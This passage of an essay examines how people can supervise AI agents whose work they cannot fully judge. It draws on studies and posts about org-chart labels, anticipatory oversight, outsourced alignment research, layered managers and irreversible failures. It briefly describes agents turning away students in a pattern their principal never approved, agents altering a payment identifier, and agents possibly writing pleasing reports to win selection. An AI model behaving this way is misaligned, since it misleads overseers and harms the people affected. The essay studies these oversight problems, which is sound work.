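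Calling an agent an employee can weaken supervision. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 1,261 managers documents with deliberate errors and told them that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Overall, the label made no significant difference. But 23% of the managers worked in organisations that list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In that group, managers caught about 37% of the errors when the author was called an "AI employee", compared with about 44% for an "AI tool". With the "AI employee" label, they also asked for additional review more often and shifted some accountability from themselves to the AI system, which nobody can discipline.

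This subgroup has only about 290 managers, divided among three labels, so the result is less reliable than one from the full sample. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, put the fall in errors found at 18%, and their employer, BCG, presents this in a summary as a finding about managers in general. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work. So these managers gave the AI employee some of a colleague's responsibility without checking its work as carefully as they would a colleague's.

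### Anticipatory oversight

For Baum and colleagues, the most important difference is that a manager can check whether a subordinate has understood. Managers often set goals and limits in advance, leave the subordinate to do the work, and assess the result. This works partly because professional training and experience have taught the subordinate much that the manager doesn't say. The manager can also ask "do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding. An AI agent hasn't had that professional training or experience, and a good answer in conversation doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly.

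Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. It declines some meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, it turns away a disproportionate number of students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have approved this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. She could approve every decision herself, but that would remove most of the benefit of having the agent.

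Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent control it before it acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must consult a person. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did and revises the agenda. For example, when she sees how many students it turned away, she discovers a priority she held but had never written down.

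The engineer's agenda might require agents to consult her before they change how the payment program identifies an order. This rule would have stopped the agent that added random numbers to the identifier. But she could think of the rule only if she already knew that the identifier prevents double charges. Anticipatory oversight may therefore reduce how much work she has to watch, but it still depends on her understanding of the design.

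Baum and colleagues want the agenda to express reasons that allow for exceptions, and they want people to be able to check the agent's behaviour against it and correct the agent promptly. They would postpone the use of high-risk systems until someone can build ones that meet these conditions. They also hold that the person in charge must answer for any harm within her role, even if she couldn't have foreseen it, did nothing wrong and deserves no blame. For example, a student who missed supervision because the agent refused a meeting is entitled to an answer from the professor, even if she can't reconstruct why the agent refused. Responsibility can thus stay with someone who no longer understands enough to give a full answer.

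Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account that has not been tested as a method, and they acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They concentrate on one person supervising one or more agents, and leave for later work systems in which agents negotiate with each other. They may also overstate how much background agents lack, since language models learn from a great deal of professional writing and have probably picked up general norms such as professors' duty to supervise students. They cite a study in which models handled prepared ethical cases well but struggled to identify the morally relevant details in cluttered situations. If that is typical, agents may have learned the relevant norms but still fail to recognise when they apply.

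### Executives who don't know the details

No chief executive of an aircraft maker could design every part of an aircraft, yet these companies mostly build safe ones. Kaplan-Moss defends this division of labour in *The Fundamental Purpose of Middle Management*. The developers who wrote a system's code know most about how it works, so good managers ask for outcomes and leave the details to them.

Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, no longer reads every line that agents write, even for software in serious use. He compares this to working in a large company, where he would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code unless something went wrong. He is still uneasy, because an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment, just as repeated successes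 led NASA's managers to accept foam falling off the space shuttle.

Kaplan-Moss's argument depends on the developers understanding the system. A manager can do without the details because somebody else in the company knows them. NASA got into difficulty as it lost people who could judge its contractors' work, although its top managers had never known all the details. If agents write and review the image-resizing service, there may be nobody to ask. So the success of ordinary executives shows that the person at the top can manage without working understanding, but not that a whole company can. The agents may understand the service and be able to explain it, but somebody must still be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

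### Buying work that you can't judge

John Wentworth doubts that people can safely buy work in a field they don't understand. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he criticises plans to have AI models do alignment research, meaning research into how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, so the expert's objections don't help.

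According to Wentworth, clients who know little about a field may wrongly think they have understood an expert. They also can't tell a real expert from a confident fake, and people who train an AI model face the same problem when they decide which answers to reward. Worst of all, clients may not notice that the work is bad, so they can't improve it by trial and error. A clearer interface helps only if its designer knows which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about the field themselves, and thinks that even partial knowledge helps.

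A reviewer of his post objected that understanding an idea is usually easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who solved a hard problem would have little hope of convincing anyone else. The reviewer also imagined training a model to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but wondered how people would know whether it still explained well when it moved on to research they couldn't check.

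*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* describes the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and notes that judging work may be only slightly easier than doing it. Its example is that in 2021 people were still confused about whether Paul Christiano or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about how fast AI would take off. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help with more conceptual work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers some reassurance, since other fields face the same difficulty and plenty of people will therefore try to solve it. But it also warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that solutions may come too late.

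There is evidence for both sides. A mathematician can rely on a proof she doesn't understand if Lean has checked it and the formal statement is right. But when agents attempted two unpublished research questions, the people who rejected their results had already worked on those questions. So Wentworth's argument is strongest where the client can't write a test that covers everything she wants.

### Long chains of managers

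*Recursive Middle Manager Hell* starts with a company with a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets. Both see results directly, because the executive sees whether customers buy and the worker sees whether the widgets come out right. When three layers of managers are added between them, the managers in the middle layer never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem. They do best by looking good to their superiors, and those who care most about promotion rise and promote people like themselves. New recruits learn this behaviour as the normal way to work.

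The post illustrates the temptation with an example from its writer's time at Spotify. He and a colleague in another office found that they were building overlapping tools to manage employees' permissions. He felt the colleague was trespassing on his territory and easily found reasons why his own project should survive. Both carried on for about another year, and neither tool was quite finished. The post offers a few such anecdotes but no systematic data, and its writer admits that its arguments are "pretty abstract and handwavy".

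The later AI edition of *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* examines which of the assumptions hold for AI. The first is that managers are hard to evaluate. An orchestrating agent that produces only reports is also hard to evaluate, but the engineer can replace it with another, keep everything else the same and compare the results, whereas a company can't rerun a year with a different manager. The engineer can also give the agent access to the code and the tests, so that it doesn't depend on other agents' reports.

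The assumption about ambition seems weaker. Carlini's agents got in one another's way, but they had no territory to defend. Selection could still have an effect similar to ambition's if people favour agents that write pleasing reports, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. Later agents could also pick up such habits from shared notes or from training on earlier agents' work, much as new recruits pick up a company's culture.

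One reader of the AI edition of *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* thought AI managers' problems would be so unlike human managers' that it would be better to think about them afresh. Another expected the middle layers to pursue substitutes for what people want, but thought companies might abandon such systems because they worked less well. Companies would do so only if they could see that the systems were performing worse.

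### Failures that show and failures that can be undone

Whether a supervisor can safely do without understanding depends a great deal on what happens when something goes wrong. The payment program could fail in any of these ways:

| | The shop can undo the harm | The shop can't undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The failure shows at once | The payment page stops loading | The program emails a false fraud warning to every customer |
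| The failure can stay hidden | A few customers pay twice and need refunds | A security flaw exposes customers' personal details |

If the payment page stops loading, the engineer can restore the previous version and ask the agents to try again. She needs little understanding to do this, and the comparison with ordinary executives works well here. If a few customers pay twice, she can refund them, but only after someone notices, and more customers pay twice in the meantime. She can't recall an email that customers have already read, so she has to prevent the mistake instead of correcting it. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on agents that send emails, delete databases or make financial trades than on agents that only draft emails.

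Reid and colleagues consider software a partial exception, because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. Long-range plans are even harder to check, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with and early mistakes affect every later step. But some software errors stay hidden too. Willison now values evidence that somebody has used a program every day for two weeks more than he values its tests. A shop that takes 50 payments a day would process 700 in two weeks. A fault that affects one payment in 100 would almost certainly occur in that time, but one that affects one in 10,000 would have only a 7% chance of occurring.

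Security flaws can be even harder to find through use, because a program that has one may still work perfectly for every honest customer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes how StrongDM, a company whose software controls access to other companies' systems, uses agents to write, test and release software. People write the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores, but no person writes or reviews the code. If the agents leave a security flaw that no scenario tests for, the scores will look normal, and an attacker may be the first person to find it.
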